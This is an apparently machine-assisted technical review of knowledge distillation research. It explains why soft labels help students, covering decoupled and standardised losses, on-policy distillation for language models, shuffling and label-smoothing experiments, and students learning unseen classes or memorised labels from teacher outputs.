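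The part in square brackets, the target-class part, compares only how much probability the teacher and student give the true class. The final sum, the non-target part, compares how they divide the remaining probability among the wrong classes. Its weight is 1 − p_t, which approaches zero as the teacher becomes more confident in the true class.

For the student that gives cat and bicycle equal probability, the target-class part of the loss at T = 1 is 0.012 and the non-target part is 0.502. The student's main error is therefore in how it splits probability between the wrong classes. But the loss multiplies the non-target part by the teacher's total wrong-class probability. The teacher gives car 0.950, so this factor is 0.050 and the error adds only 0.050 × 0.502 = 0.025 to the loss. Raising the temperature to 3 increases the factor to 0.335. If the teacher had given car 0.999 at T = 1, the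 factor would have been only 0.001.

Zhao and colleagues replaced the factor with a constant. Their loss, DKD, is α times the target-class part plus β times the non-target part.

### What each part contributes

They first tested each part alone by training students on CIFAR-100 with that part plus the ordinary hard-label loss, at T = 4. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Teacher and student | No teacher | Ordinary distillation | Target-class part only | Non-target part only |
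|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet32×4, ResNet8×4 | 72.50 | 73.63 | 68.63 | 74.26 |
| ResNet32×4, ShuffleNet-V1 | 70.50 | 74.29 | 70.52 | 74.91 |
| WRN-40-2, WRN-16-2 | 73.26 | 74.96 | 70.96 | 74.76 |
| WRN-40-2, ShuffleNet-V1 | 70.50 | 74.92 | 70.62 | 75.12 |

The non-target part alone matches or beats ordinary distillation in three of the four cases, which is good evidence that most of the benefit comes from how the teacher divides probability among the wrong classes. The target-class part still helps, though. The last column drops that part but also uses the non-target part at full weight, whereas ordinary distillation multiplies it by 1 − p_t. With both parts at full weight, ResNet8×4 reached 74.79%, compared with 74.26% for the non-target part alone. Raising β to 8 increased accuracy to 76.32%, and removing the target-class part at that setting lowered it by a full percentage point.

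When used alone, the target-class part lowers accuracy because of the temperature. At T = 4, it raises the wrong-class logits without distinguishing between them. For WRN-16-2, accuracy with this part alone was 73.24% at T = 1, almost the same as with no teacher, and fell steadily to 70.96% as T rose to 4.

Zhao and colleagues think the target-class part conveys how difficult each example is, which matters little on CIFAR-100 because networks fit its training set almost perfectly. Adding this part to the non-target part helped more when they made the data harder. With strongly distorted training images, adding the target-class part raised ResNet8×4's accuracy from 73.82% to 75.33%.

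They also argued that confident predictions contain the best information about wrong classes. Applying the non-target part only to the more confident half of the training images gave 74.23% accuracy, against 73.96% for the other half, but this difference is too small to be strong evidence for the claim.

The best β depends on the teacher. It was 2 for a teacher whose true-class logit was on average 5.4 above the next highest, and 8 for one with a gap of 8.4. This fits the derivation, since a wider gap shrinks the factor that β compensates for. But β was chosen using accuracy on the same 10,000 images as the final results, which probably inflates DKD's accuracy slightly.

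### Matching proportions instead of sizes

Sun, Ren and colleagues (2024) argue in *Logit Standardization in Knowledge Distillation* that ordinary distillation requires the student to match the teacher too closely. If the two share a temperature, the loss reaches zero only when the difference between any two of the student's logits equals the corresponding difference for the teacher. They point out that a small network may be unable to produce logits with as wide a range as the teacher's, and doesn't need to.

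Logit standardisation subtracts the mean from each set of logits and divides the result by the set's standard deviation before applying softmax. Suppose a student's logits for the car image are 3, 2 and 1, a third of the teacher's. Its ordinary loss at T = 1 is 0.253, much higher than the 0.037 of the student that gives cat and bicycle equal probabilities. After standardisation, its logits match the teacher's and its loss is zero.

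With a weight of 9 on the distillation loss, standardising raised ResNet8×4's accuracy from 73.33% to 76.62%. Ordinary distillation did better with a weight of 6 (74.45%), so the fairer gain is about 2.2 points rather than 3.3. The same experiment supports DKD, because simply increasing the weight of the ordinary loss never brought this student near 76%, and at a weight of 12 its accuracy fell to 68.29%.

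Huang, You and colleagues (2022), in *Knowledge Distillation from A Stronger Teacher*, relaxed the match in another way. Their method, DIST, replaces KL divergence with one minus the Pearson correlation, which doesn't change when either set of probabilities is rescaled or shifted. DIST applies this measure across the classes for each image and across the images in a training batch for each class.

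Small probabilities barely affect the correlation across classes. For the student that gives cat and bicycle equal probability, this correlation is already 0.999 at T = 1, because the large probability for car dominates. The correlation across images is more promising. With 100 classes and 64 images per batch, about half the classes have no image in the batch. For those classes, the correlation compares only wrong-class probabilities, and their small size doesn't matter. The student therefore learns which images look more like a cat than others, which is close to the instance deviation.

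### Why better teachers can make worse students

Both DKD and standardisation offer an explanation for a puzzle in distillation, which is that a more accurate teacher often produces a less accurate student. Zhao and colleagues blame the factor 1 − p_t, since better teachers tend to be more confident. Sun and colleagues blame the mismatch in the size of the logits. Their tables allow a comparison, with WRN-16-2 as the student on CIFAR-100:

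| Teacher | Teacher's accuracy | Ordinary | Standardised | DKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-40-2 | 75.61 | 74.92 | 76.11 | 76.24 |
| WRN-16-4 | 77.51 | 75.79 | 76.72 | 76.00 |
| WRN-28-4 | 78.60 | 75.04 | 75.77 | 76.45 |
| ResNet50 | 79.34 | 75.36 | 76.24 | 76.60 |

Standardising helps with every teacher, but the student taught by WRN-28-4 still scores about a point lower than the one taught by WRN-16-4. With DKD, the two best teachers produce the two best students. This favours the confidence explanation, although the differences are small and only one student architecture was tested.

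DIST also removes most of the problem. Huang and colleagues used a strong ResNet-50 trained by other researchers as the teacher on ImageNet. Ordinary distillation lowered a ResNet-18 student's accuracy from 73.4% without a teacher to 72.6%, while DIST raised it to 74.5%.

### Are the smallest probabilities signal or noise?

Guan, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Logits Distillation with Plug&Play Kendall's τ Ranking Loss*, treat the probabilities of unlikely classes as useful signal. They add a loss term based on Kendall's τ, which is the share of class pairs that teacher and student put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. With 100 classes there are 4,950 pairs, and only 99 of them involve the top class, so the measure depends almost entirely on the order of the other classes. To make the term trainable, they replace the yes-or-no comparison of each pair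 with a smooth function of the logit difference.

Across five teacher-student pairs in which the two networks had different architectures, adding the term improved ordinary distillation by 1.5 points on average, but improved DKD by only 0.4. The term and DKD probably recover much of the same information.

In *DeepKD*, Huang, Song and colleagues (2025) treat the low-confidence classes as noise, at least early in training. Their method starts with a few of the most probable classes and gradually adds more.

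Zheng and Cheng (2025) argue in *Rethinking Decoupled Knowledge Distillation* that a high probability for the second most probable class can suppress the small probabilities, just as the top class does. Their method, GDKD, puts the teacher's five most probable classes in one group and the rest in another. It then compares the student with the teacher on each group's total probability and on the proportions within each group. The table gives their comparison on ImageNet, in per cent. ReviewKD matches the networks' internal features instead of their outputs.

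| Method | ResNet-18 student | MobileNet-V1 student |
|---|---|---|
| No teacher | 69.75 | 68.87 |
| Ordinary distillation | 71.03 | 70.50 |
| Standardised logits | 71.42 | 72.18 |
| DIST | 71.57 | 73.09 |
| DKD | 71.70 | 72.05 |
| GDKD | 72.26 | 73.25 |
| ReviewKD | 71.61 | 72.56 |

The better output-based methods now match or beat feature matching on this kind of task without access to the teacher's internal layers. Object detection is an exception because, as Zhao and colleagues found, class scores alone can't convey where an object is.

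### Does the original loss need replacing?

*A Unified Revisit of Temperature in Classification-Based Knowledge Distillation* (Frank and Davis, 2026) is the strongest challenge to the newer losses. Frank and Davis compared the 2015 method with seven successors, including DKD, DIST and standardised logits. With pretrained teachers, larger students and much longer training, no method consistently beat the others.

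They also tried temperatures up to 40, while most earlier work used 1 to 5. In most of their longest runs, accuracy rose from T = 1 to T = 10 and then levelled off. At T = 10 the teacher's top probability was less than 0.01 above any other. With a hundred classes, 1 − p_t is then nearly 1, so the suppression that DKD was designed to fix almost disappears. A high temperature and long training may therefore achieve much of what the newer losses achieve in short runs at T = 4. Low temperatures were still substantially better with the SGD optimiser and only a few passes through the data.

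Frank and Davis used teachers trained with label smoothing, which Chandrasegaran and colleagues had found harmful for a small student at a temperature of 3. Frank and Davis didn't compare smoothed with unsmoothed teachers, but their results show that a smoothed teacher and a high temperature can work well together.

Softening doesn't help on every dataset. *ADS-C* (2026), a paper on preventing people from copying a classifier through its outputs, reports that serving probabilities at T = 4 improved the copier's student by 4.7 points on CIFAR-100 but made it 1.0 point worse on CIFAR-10. The gain was only 1.6 points on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, so the number of classes can't explain the pattern. The paper attributes it to differences in how much usable structure the teachers' non-target probabilities contain.

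New temperature rules keep appearing. *Consistently Informative Soft-Label Temperature for Knowledge Distillation* (2026) tests one on both image classifiers and language models.

### Language models

With language models, every position in a text can serve as a distillation example, but storing the teacher's outputs takes a lot of space. For a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the teacher's full output on a 2,000-token answer is 64 million numbers.

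When the training text is fixed, engineers can compute the teacher's output in advance and keep only the largest values. *Let the Data Decide* (2026) does this for continued pre-training. It stores the teacher's k largest logits at each position, optionally softens them with a temperature, and compares them with the student's full output.

Much of the 2026 research is on on-policy distillation, in which the student writes an answer and the teacher scores the student's own text. This trains the student on the situations it will actually meet, including those that follow its own mistakes. The usual loss is the reverse KL divergence, Σ qᵢ log(qᵢ/pᵢ), which weights each token by the student's probability q instead of the teacher's p. Its derivative with respect to the student's logit is

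∂KL/∂zᵢ = qᵢ (log(qᵢ/pᵢ) − KL)

Suppose the teacher assigns a token a probability of 0.1 and the student assigns it one in a million. In ordinary distillation at T = 1, the gradient on that token's logit is about −0.1. With the reverse KL divergence it is only about −0.00001, so the student learns very slowly about tokens to which it assigns almost no probability.

*Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) describes three ways to compute this loss:

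- The full-vocabulary version compares all the tokens, which takes the most memory.
- The top-k version compares a small subset. In *On-policy Distillation with Verifiable Reward* (2026), these are the tokens the student considers most likely.
- The sampled-token version looks only at the token the student actually wrote, and rewards it by log(p/q).

The sampled-token version is the most common. *DIAL-OPD* (2026) explains that it needs only one number from the teacher per position. Averaged over many samples, it estimates the same divergence as the full version, but the estimate is noisy, and a token with a probability of one in a million is almost never sampled. The top-k version is less noisy because it drops what *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models II* (2026) calls "the distribution's tail".

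All three versions work on one position at a time. *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?* (2026) calls this myopic and contrasts it with sequence-level distillation, which evaluates whole answers through reinforcement learning.

The extra probabilities seem to help. *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (2026) compared the full-vocabulary and sampled-token versions on Qwen3-4B, a small open model. The full-vocabulary version scored 84.1 and 60.0 on the two measures reported, against 82.1 and 57.3 for the sampled-token version. This supports using more than one token's score, but it isn't evidence that Hinton's extremely improbable answers help. The reverse divergence gives those answers almost no weight, so the gain more likely comes from plausible alternatives that the student could have written but didn't.

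## Is it the feature information that helps the student?

The feature information explains only part of the student's gain in accuracy. A student learns from the pattern of its teacher's wrong-class probabilities, but much of the gain remains when researchers scramble that pattern or replace it with an even split. Soft labels also change how much each example counts, discourage overfitting and make the training signal less noisy. These effects can raise accuracy even if the student learns nothing about which features an image contains.

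### The case for feature information

The best evidence comes from decoupled distillation, where students that learned only the wrong-class pattern usually did at least as well as those trained on the full output.

The pattern also reflects real relations between classes. In *Understanding and Improving Knowledge Distillation*, Tang, Shivanna and colleagues (2020) trained a ResNet-56 on CIFAR-100, whose 100 classes form 20 groups of five related ones. They checked which classes' probabilities rose and fell together across 10,000 images. They saw no structure at T = 3, but the groups stood out at T = 10. Using only each image's ten largest probabilities gave nearly the same result. Under the multi-view theory, the ways an image's probabilities differ from its class average can also teach a student features it would otherwise miss.

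None of this proves that the student needs the correct pattern, because matching any fixed split of the wrong-class probability, even a meaningless one, also constrains the student. A test has to disrupt the pattern while keeping the rest of the label the same.

### Born-again networks and the shuffling test

Furlanello and colleagues ran such a test on their born-again networks, which are students with the same architecture as their teachers. The students learned from their teachers' probabilities at T = 1, without hard labels, and nearly all of them beat their teachers on CIFAR-100. Compression did not cause the gain, because the students were no smaller than their teachers.

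They then trained two other kinds of student:

- For the weighting test, they used hard labels but multiplied each image's loss by the teacher's top probability, divided by the total for the batch.
- For the shuffling test, they kept the teacher's top probability and randomly reassigned the others among the remaining classes.

The table gives test errors on CIFAR-100 in per cent for four sizes of DenseNet.

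| Network | Teacher | Full output | Shuffled | Weighted hard labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-112-33 | 18.25 | 16.95 | 17.84 | 17.84 |
| DenseNet-90-60 | 17.69 | 16.69 | 17.43 | 17.42 |
| DenseNet-80-80 | 17.16 | 16.36 | 16.84 | 17.16 |
| DenseNet-80-120 | 16.87 | 16.00 | 16.34 | 17.12 |

Students trained on shuffled outputs beat their teachers every time and kept, on average, 38% of the improvement from full outputs. Students trained on the full outputs scored 0.34 to 0.89 points higher still, so the correct pattern helps too. A difference of 0.3 points is only 30 test images, so the average is more reliable than any single result. In Furlanello and colleagues' table, weighting alone helped two networks, made no difference to one and harmed the largest, although they count three improvements.

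If training reshuffles the wrong-class probabilities each time an image comes up, the average label keeps only the teacher's confidence in that image. For the car seen from the front, the teacher's probabilities are 0.950 for car, 0.047 for cat and 0.002 for bicycle. Shuffling gives the 0.047 to cat half the time and to bicycle the other half, so the average label is 0.950 for car and about 0.025 for each of the others. Cross-entropy is linear in the label, so the student's average gradient is the same as if the label had split the remainder evenly. Furlanello and colleagues credited the gain to "higher order moments" of the output that shuffling preserves, but with fresh shuffles those would have no effect on the average gradient.

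### Weighting examples by the teacher's confidence

Confidence can help by changing how much each image counts. At T = 1, the push on the true class's logit is 1 − q with a hard label and p − q with a soft one, where q and p are the student's and the teacher's probabilities for that class. The ratio of the soft push to the hard one is

ω = (p − q)/(1 − q)

Suppose the student gives the true class a probability of 0.6. If the teacher gives it 0.95, the push to raise the student's score for that class is 88% as strong as with the hard label. If the teacher gives it 0.7, the push is only 25% as strong, and at 0.3 the student lowers its score for the true class. Training therefore concentrates on images that the teacher finds easy and gives less weight to those whose labels look doubtful. Tang and colleagues compare this to curriculum learning, in which a network starts with easy examples.

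They also corrected the weighting in the born-again experiment. The weight should depend on the teacher's probability for the true class rather than its top probability, because otherwise a misleading image that the teacher confidently misclassifies would get a high weight.

The weighting test was also weak because the weights are almost equal if the teacher is almost certain about every training image. The student then gets something very close to ordinary training.

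### Teachers with little or nothing to teach

Regularisation is anything in training that discourages a network from fitting its training examples too closely. Yuan, Tay and colleagues (2019), in *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation via Label Smoothing Regularization*, argued that soft labels help the student at least as much through regularisation as through information about the similarity between classes. They found that weak networks could improve stronger ones by acting as their teachers. A MobileNetV2 teacher, which scored 68.38% on CIFAR-100, raised a ResNet-18's accuracy from 75.87% to 77.28%.

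They also used a ResNet-18 teacher trained for a single pass through the data, with an accuracy of 15.48%. Finally, they wrote a label by hand that gives the correct class 0.99 and splits the rest evenly among the other classes, then softened it at a temperature of 20 or more. They call this teacher-free distillation. The table compares CIFAR-100 accuracies in per cent.

| Student | Hard labels | Trained teacher | One-pass teacher | Hand-made label | Label smoothing |
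|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 68.38 | 71.05 | 70.65 | 70.88 | 69.32 |
| ShuffleNetV2 | 70.34 | 72.05 | 71.82 | 72.09 | 70.83 |
| ResNet-18 | 75.87 | 77.19 | – | 77.36 | 77.26 |

The one-pass teacher is weaker evidence than it seems. Its 15.48% accuracy is about fifteen times what guessing would achieve with 100 classes, and a network at that stage may already have learned which classes look alike.

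The hand-made label is much better evidence, because it contains no information about the image beyond its class. At T = 20 it gives the correct class 0.0157 and every other class 0.0099. A student matches it exactly when its logits for the wrong classes are all equal and its logit for the correct class is 9.2 higher. This limits the student's confidence, as label smoothing does. The high temperature also makes the loss sensitive to differences among very low logits, which may be why the two small networks gained more from the hand-made label than from ordinary smoothing.

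*Two mathematical models of knowledge distillation* (2026) summarises theoretical support from Mobahi and colleagues, who analysed repeated self-distillation in a simpler kind of model. Each round shrinks the model's coefficients further, which strongly regularises it.

*Knowledge Distillation ≈ Label Smoothing* (2023) disputes that the two methods are equivalent. Label smoothing makes a network's predictions more spread out, but the paper reports evidence from experiments on four classification tasks that distillation can make them less spread out. So although regularisation can produce gains as large as a trained teacher's in some settings, distillation doesn't always work by making the student less confident.

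### Less noisy labels

A blurred photo that could show a cat or a dog gets only one hard label. In *A Statistical Perspective on Distillation*, Menon, Rawat and colleagues (2021) treat that label as a random draw, and argue that soft labels help because they give the student the probability of each class instead.

Let p\*(y|x) be the true probability that image x has label y, and ℓ(y, f(x)) the loss of network f for that label. Training aims to minimise the expected loss over all possible images and labels:

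R(f) = E_x [ Σ_y p\*(y|x) ℓ(y, f(x)) ]

With N training images and hard labels, we estimate this by averaging the loss for the one label drawn for each image. A perfect teacher, which Menon and colleagues call a Bayes teacher, would supply the true probabilities and let us use all the labels:

R̂\*(f) = (1/N) Σₙ Σ_y p\*(y|xₙ) ℓ(y, f(xₙ))

Both estimates are correct on average, but the one from hard labels varies more between training sets. The difference is

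Var(hard labels) − Var(true probabilities) = (1/N) E_x [ Var_{y|x} ℓ(y, f(x)) ]

The right-hand side is never negative, and it measures how much of the variation comes from the random choice of labels. Suppose an image has a 90% chance of being labelled "cat" and a 10% chance of being labelled "dog", and the network predicts exactly those probabilities. With a hard label, its loss is 0.105 if the label is "cat" and 2.303 if it is "dog", so the loss has a standard deviation of 0.66. With the true probabilities as the target, the loss is always 0.325.

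Real teachers only estimate p\*. Menon and colleagues bound the expected squared error of the resulting training objective R̃, where pᵗ is the teacher's output and C a constant:

E[(R̃(f) − R(f))²] ≤ (1/N) Var[Σ_y pᵗ(y|x) ℓ(y, f(x))] + C (E‖pᵗ(x) − p\*(x)‖)²

More training images shrink the variance term but not the error in the teacher's probabilities. A good teacher therefore has accurate probabilities, even if another network picks the correct class more often. To test this, researchers trained ResNets with 8 to 56 layers on CIFAR-100 and distilled each into an 8-layer student. Deeper teachers picked the correct class more often, but the 14-layer teacher had the most accurate probabilities on test images, and its student was the most accurate. *SGD-Based Knowledge Distillation with Bayesian Teachers* (2026) also found that teachers whose probabilities were closer to the true ones made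 the student's training less noisy and its accuracy higher.

*Why distillation helps* (2020), an earlier version of the argument, explains label smoothing in the same terms. Smoothing reduces the noise in the labels but makes them systematically wrong, and it helps as long as this systematic error is small.

Because p\* depends on the image, this account gives a statistical reason why knowing what else an image resembles could help the student. But the benefit it describes comes almost entirely from ambiguous images. When only one label is plausible, as for most CIFAR-10H photos, there is hardly any label noise to remove. A probability of one in a million makes almost no difference to the variance, so the theory doesn't explain why the garbage-truck probability in Hinton's example should matter.

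*Knowledge Distillation Based on Transformed Teacher Matching* (2024) also points out that the variance result follows directly from a standard identity and doesn't explain why the student's accuracy should improve. It adds that the analysis leaves out the student's temperature, which Hinton's method sets equal to the teacher's.

### Separating the effects

Tang and colleagues tried to measure the contributions separately by building labels from parts of the teacher's output:

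- KD-pt keeps the teacher's probability for the true class on each image and splits the rest evenly.
- KD-sim gives every image of a class the same soft label, based on how similar the teacher's final-layer weights for the classes are.
- KD-pt+sim is the average of KD-pt and KD-sim.
- KD-topk keeps the largest k probabilities for each image and splits the rest evenly.

The students were a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-100 and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. Accuracies are averages of four runs, in per cent.

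| Label | Image's own confidence | Class similarity | Image's own wrong-class pattern | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard label | no | no | no | 72.51 | 76.34 |
| Label smoothing | no | no | no | 73.87 | 76.83 |
| KD-sim | no | yes | no | 74.30 | 76.95 |
| KD-pt | yes | no | no | 75.08 | 77.00 |
| KD-pt+sim | yes | yes | no | 75.24 | 77.17 |
| Full output | yes | yes | yes | 75.94 | 77.49 |
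| KD-topk | yes | yes | largest k only | 76.17 | 77.85 |

Label smoothing alone achieved about 40% of the full gain on both datasets. KD-pt, which is roughly equivalent to the shuffling test, achieved 75% on CIFAR-100 and 57% on ImageNet. Combining confidence with class similarity achieved 80% and 72%, respectively.

The remaining 20% to 28% is the best estimate in these results of what an image's own wrong-class pattern contributes. It is probably too high, because averaging KD-pt and KD-sim halves the strength of each, and similarities between weights may be a poor substitute for the teacher's actual class averages.

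KD-topk did best with k = 25 on CIFAR-100 and k = 500 on ImageNet. On ImageNet it beat distillation from the full output by 0.36 points, far more than the variation between runs, so evening out the probabilities of the 500 least likely classes helped. Tang and colleagues consider those probabilities noise, which conflicts with Hinton's emphasis on extremely improbable answers.

They also generated artificial data with controlled similarity between classes. When the classes were completely unrelated, accuracy was 38.5% with hard labels, 51.9% with KD-sim, 56.0% with the full output and 57.1% with KD-pt. KD-sim had no similarity to convey, so its gain of 13 points must have come from other effects of soft labels. When classes in the same group were fairly similar, KD-sim (57.2%) did better than KD-pt (56.3%), and the full output (57.7%) did slightly better than both. Information about class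 similarity therefore helps when the data contain such similarity, but a gain from similarity-based labels doesn't prove that this information caused the gain.

### How closely students match their teachers

A student that learned everything in its teacher's outputs would make the same predictions as the teacher. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) measured how often teacher and student choose the same top class. When they distilled a ResNet-56 into another ResNet-56 on CIFAR-100, the two agreed on fewer than 80% of test images, even with 50,000 extra synthetic training images.

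Those extra images brought the student closer to its teacher but made it less accurate. This can happen because a student can only be more accurate than its teacher by disagreeing with it. When the teacher was a more accurate ensemble of three networks, a closer match was associated with slightly higher accuracy.

The student had the same architecture as its teacher, so it could have matched the teacher perfectly, but training didn't find that solution. In a simplified experiment with a ResNet-20, agreement on the training images was 79.0% after 300 passes through the data and only 83.3% after 5,000. Stanton and colleagues then started the student from a blend of random weights and the teacher's final weights. When the teacher's weights made up 37.5% of the blend, the student reached nearly 100% agreement, but at 25% or less it got stuck in a worse solution.

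A student taught by a different, independently trained teacher often agreed with the original teacher nearly as much as that teacher's own student did. Much of the agreement between teacher and student must therefore come from what any good network learns from the data.

### Traits that pass from teacher to student

A student can pick up particular traits of its teacher even when the two don't fully agree. Ojha, Li and colleagues (2022), in *What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?*, trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet photos with randomly altered colours. The ResNet-50 gave a photo and its recoloured copy the same label 92.5% of the time. A ResNet-18 trained on hard labels, without recoloured photos, did so 71.3% of the time. A ResNet-18 trained on the ResNet-50's outputs, also without recoloured photos, did so 82.1% of the time. Students of a teacher without colour training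 scored considerably lower.

Ojha and colleagues then replaced the teacher with soft labels made by adding random noise to the hard labels. These labels raised the student's accuracy from 70.04% to 70.49%, compared with 71.10% with the real teacher. They therefore produced 42% of the real teacher's gain, close to the share that Tang and colleagues obtained with label smoothing. But they barely changed how the student responded to colour. This is strong evidence that distillation passes on something specific to the teacher as well as regularising the student.

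Distillation also passes a teacher's weaknesses to its student. Adversarial images crafted to fool the ResNet-50 fooled an independent ResNet-18 44.2% of the time and distilled ResNet-18s 48% to 52% of the time. In a similar test with VGG networks, images crafted against an unrelated network fooled the independent and distilled students about equally, so distillation hadn't made the students easier to fool in general. Another student became more vulnerable to images crafted to fool its teacher even though distillation had lowered its accuracy from 70.03% to 69.23%, so measuring accuracy alone can miss a transfer of information.

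Very little passed from a transformer to a ResNet, probably because the two architectures process images so differently.

Ojha and colleagues give a geometric explanation. A hard label shows only which side of the decision boundary an image lies on, whereas the teacher's probability also shows how far the image is from the boundary. For a linear classifier with two classes and m input features, the teacher's scores on m + 1 suitably varied images determine its weights and bias. A student that matches those scores must become a copy of the teacher, while many boundaries would fit the hard labels. With two classes there is only one wrong class, so all of this information comes from the teacher's confidence rather than from a pattern among wrong classes.

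### Kang and Kim: features and confusions

Kang and Kim (2026), in *What Do Students Learn?*, looked at the features inside the networks. They trained 20 ResNet-18 baselines on hard labels, 20 ResNet-18 students by distillation at T = 2, and 20 ResNet-152 teachers, all on CIFAR-100. They then used a method by Jiang and colleagues called the interaction tensor:

1. Reduce each network's penultimate features to the 50 directions along which they vary most.
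2. Group directions from different networks that respond to the same images, and count each group as one feature.
3. Record which features exceed a threshold for each network and image.

The average image activated about 71 features in the baselines, 60 in the students and 59 in the teachers. Students shared 170 features with teachers, while baselines shared only 96. Most of the features that students lacked were active on only a few images. Kang and Kim conclude that distillation is a form of regularisation that favours a compact set of reusable features.

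Each network contributes at most 50 directions, so the figure of 71 must combine features from several of the 20 baselines. A combined count would fall if the students became more like one another, even if each used as many features as a baseline. The result is therefore good evidence that students resemble their teachers more than baselines do, but weaker evidence that each student uses fewer features.

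Kang and Kim also asked whether a network trained without a teacher already learns which classes are similar. They compared the teacher's average wrong-class probabilities for each class with the baseline's confusion matrix, which gives the share of each class's test images that the network assigned to each other class. The correlation was 0.85, and the average cosine similarity, which compares the patterns one class at a time, was 0.76. The magnitudes matched less well, with an average overlap of 0.38 on a scale where 1 means identical.

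The correlation of 0.85 is much stronger evidence that the output reveals similarities between classes than that it reveals features of a particular input. Both tables are class averages, so the correlation can't show whether the output reveals a particular car's headlights. The baselines also learned these similarities from hard labels alone, so the similarities seem to be a property of the data that a student could find without a teacher.

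*Exploring Dark Knowledge under Various Teacher Capacities and Addressing Capacity Mismatch* (2024) reports that small and large teachers gave their highest wrong-class probabilities to nearly the same classes, although the large teachers' probabilities varied less. Those comparisons used single images, so the results could reflect the class, the image or both.

Kang and Kim's confusion distillation trains a network alternately on hard labels and on soft labels, one per class, taken from the network's own running confusion matrix. With 200 passes through the data, accuracy rose from 75.86% to 76.85% for ResNet-18, rose by only 0.26 and 0.15 points for two larger ResNets, and fell by 0.32 points for a DenseNet. Training for 300 passes gave gains of 0.6 to 1.3 points, but the baselines had only 200. These results modestly support the value of class similarity, though some of the gain may come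 from the regularising effect of soft labels.

### What shuffling and averaging can separate

Shuffling the wrong-class probabilities removes information about both the class and the image. The label no longer shows that cars in general resemble trucks, or that this car's headlights resemble a cat's eyes. The accuracy lost by shuffling is therefore evidence that the pattern of probabilities matters, but we can't tell how much of the loss comes from each kind of information.

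Averaging a teacher's outputs over each class keeps information about which classes are similar but removes everything specific to an image, including the teacher's confidence in it. If students do worse with averaged labels, the cause could be the missing feature information or the missing confidence, which weights the training examples.

The teacher's confidence, which shuffling leaves unchanged, also contains feature information. A teacher may be less sure of a car because its headlights resemble a cat's eyes, and the two-class example shows that confidence alone can be enough to copy a classifier. Regularisation therefore can't explain all the gains that remain after shuffling.

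A cleaner test would swap the wrong-class patterns of two images from the same class and keep each image's true-class probability unchanged. The car seen from the front would then get 0.002 for cat and 0.047 for bicycle, and the car seen from the side would get the reverse. The class average and both confidences would stay the same, and only the link between the headlights and "cat" would disappear. Ideally, the experiment would also measure the student's traits, such as sensitivity to colour, because a student can learn features from its teacher without becoming more accurate.

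## What can a student learn that its own training examples do not show?

A student can learn to recognise a digit that never appears in its training images, because the teacher's scores for images of other digits carry information about features they share with the missing one. It can also recover labels that only the teacher was trained on, or acquire the teacher's preference for a particular animal from lists of numbers the teacher generated. These last two results depend mostly on information about the teacher's weights rather than image features, and the teacher's outputs can reveal that information even when the input is pure noise.

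### The missing 3

Hinton and colleagues trained a student on MNIST images with every 3 removed, then tested it on all ten digits. It made 206 errors on the 10,000 test images, 133 of them on the 1,010 threes, so it recognised 87% of the threes although its training images included none.

Most of the errors came from the bias for "3", a constant that the network adds to that class's logit for every image. Training had made it much too low, presumably because a low score for "3" was never wrong. Raising the bias by 3.5 cut the total to 109 errors, 14 of them on 3s, though errors on the other digits rose from 73 to 95. A student that had seen all ten digits made 74 errors.

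In a harder version of the experiment, the student was trained only on 7s and 8s. It misclassified 47.3% of the test images, but this fell to 13.2% after the researchers lowered its biases for those two classes by 7.6. The student must have recognised many other digits even before the correction, because they make up about 80% of the test images.

The researchers chose these corrections using the test images, which makes the results look slightly better than they should. But one or two constants can't hold enough information for a network to learn what a 3 looks like.

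The shape has to come from the scores for "3" on other digits. Suppose a digit has three features: a curve at the top right, a curve at the bottom right, and strokes on the left. The teacher's weights for "3" are 4, 4 and −5. (The numbers are invented, and this example leaves out the bias.)

| Image | Top-right curve | Bottom-right curve | Left strokes | Teacher's logit for "3" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
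| A 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| A 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| An 8 | 1 | 1 | 2 | −2 |

Only one set of weights produces all three logits, so a student that matches them must also learn the weights 4, 4 and −5. A real 3 has both curves and no left strokes, so the student gives it a logit of 8, twice the highest in its training data. With hard labels, the student would only have learned to keep the score for "3" low on all three images.

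The student can also learn from differences between images of the same digit. Hinton and colleagues' slides show one 2 that resembles a 3 and another that doesn't. The student has to respond to the strokes that distinguish them in order to match the teacher's scores for both.

This result is the best evidence in the distillation literature that the scores convey features. Regularisation can't explain it, because a network can't learn a class from labels that contain no information about that class. The student also can't have copied the teacher's weights one for one, because its layers were smaller.

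### Labels that only the teacher memorised

In *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*, Behrens and Zdeborová (2025) tested whether a student can also learn something that no feature predicts. They used random inputs with random labels, which a teacher can only memorise because there is no pattern to find. They then trained a student on the teacher's soft labels for some of the examples and tested it on the rest.

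In the simplest demonstration, the inputs were points on a plane, each randomly assigned one of three labels. Students trained on the teacher's soft labels for 60% of the points classified about 50% of the remaining points correctly. Students trained on hard labels got about 30% right, roughly what guessing would give.

A student can learn answers that its own training examples do not show because the soft labels reveal the teacher's weights. In Ojha and colleagues' two-class example, the teacher is linear and has d weights. Each example's logit gives one equation in those weights, so d independent examples determine them all. The student can then reproduce all the teacher's answers, including the memorised ones.

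A linear student with d weights must see at least d of the teacher's examples to predict the labels of the rest. A linear teacher can memorise at most about 2d random labels, so the student has to see more than half of them. Behrens and Zdeborová confirmed the need for d examples in a test with 1,600 weights, where the student saw 80% of the examples. The student became almost perfect on the hidden examples when the teacher had memorised about 2,000, of which the student saw about 1,600. The researchers computed the student's weights directly from the equations, so it didn't need to start from the same weights as the teacher.

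Some student networks with a hidden layer memorised their soft labels and did only somewhat better than chance on the held-out examples. Others, given enough examples, jumped to 100% accuracy on both the training and held-out examples partway through training, as they began to match the teacher on all inputs.

Distillation temperatures near zero and extremely high ones both hide information about the teacher from the student. Between these extremes, a higher temperature pushes the student towards copying the teacher's whole function.

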